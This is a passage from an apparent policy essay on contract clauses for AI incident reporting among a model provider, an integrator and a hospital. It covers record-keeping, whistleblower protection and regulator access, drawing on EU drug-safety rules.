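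A company with the right to file alone can report without waiting for the others to agree on the cause. If the model provider thinks the integrator's software caused the incident, it can send the authority its own account under the same case number. The hospital, as deployer, needs the same right in its contract with the integrator, since it may be the only party willing to report.

The records clause should also bind cloud resellers and other subcontractors, as the European Commission's drug rules do. Authorities can enforce those rules, but they normally can't enforce a contract they haven't signed. If the model provider refused to produce its logs, the integrator would have to take it to court or the authority would have to rely on its own powers. Companies should treat the clause as a way to get evidence faster until legislators give AI authorities the same right of access as drug inspectors.

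The contract needs to protect whistleblowers because the law covers only some of them. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who work for contractors and suppliers. But an engineer who reports a dangerous product may not know whether it breaks the Act, and the hospital's letter tool probably falls outside the high-risk rules. California's AI law protects only frontier developers' employees who deal with the most serious safety risks, so it wouldn't help an engineer at the integrator.

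A model provider can also pressure people it doesn't employ. It might ask the integrator to take an engineer off the project, or hint that the integrator's access to the next model depends on its staff being more discreet. The suggested clause covers this by forbidding either company from asking the other to impose a penalty.

The companies can remove prices and unrelated commercial terms before showing the agreement to deployers. An authority should be able to see the full text, because a payment term could take away the integrator's discount if it reports too many incidents.

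### Whether access makes companies write less down

If regulators can read everything, employees may stop writing candidly. An engineer who suspects that an update caused the stroke might phone the model provider instead of emailing, or describe the failure as an "unexpected output". The regulator could then read the file but would find nothing useful in it.

Inspections pose a real risk to candour, and although the drug rules don't prove that it survives intact, they do show ways to limit the damage. The 2012 regulation required companies to record every deviation from their safety procedures in the master file until they had resolved it. Since February 2026, they have had to record only major and critical deviations there, which reduces paperwork and gives staff less reason to hide small mistakes. Under the draft guidance on the master file, companies would likewise include a note of significant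 audit findings and the plan to fix them, with a reference to the full audit report instead of a copy.

An AI agreement could make the same distinction. The companies would have to record the prompt, the output, the model version, the harm and the steps they took. Engineers could explore possible causes in working notes kept out of the shared file, as long as they record their findings when they finish. The notes could still be subpoenaed, but staff would know that not everything they wrote was for an inspector.

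Required fields also make omissions easy to spot. If the integrator's report has a time and a case number but nothing under "model version", an auditor can ask why. Software creates many of the most useful records automatically, so the log shows what the model received even if an employee avoids email. Deleting the log would be a separate breach of the agreement.

Giving a regulator confidential access is also less threatening to a company than publication. Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office may use information it collects through its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. That protects a company from some unrelated investigations, but the stroke patient's lawyer could still ask a court to order the company to produce its own copy of the information.
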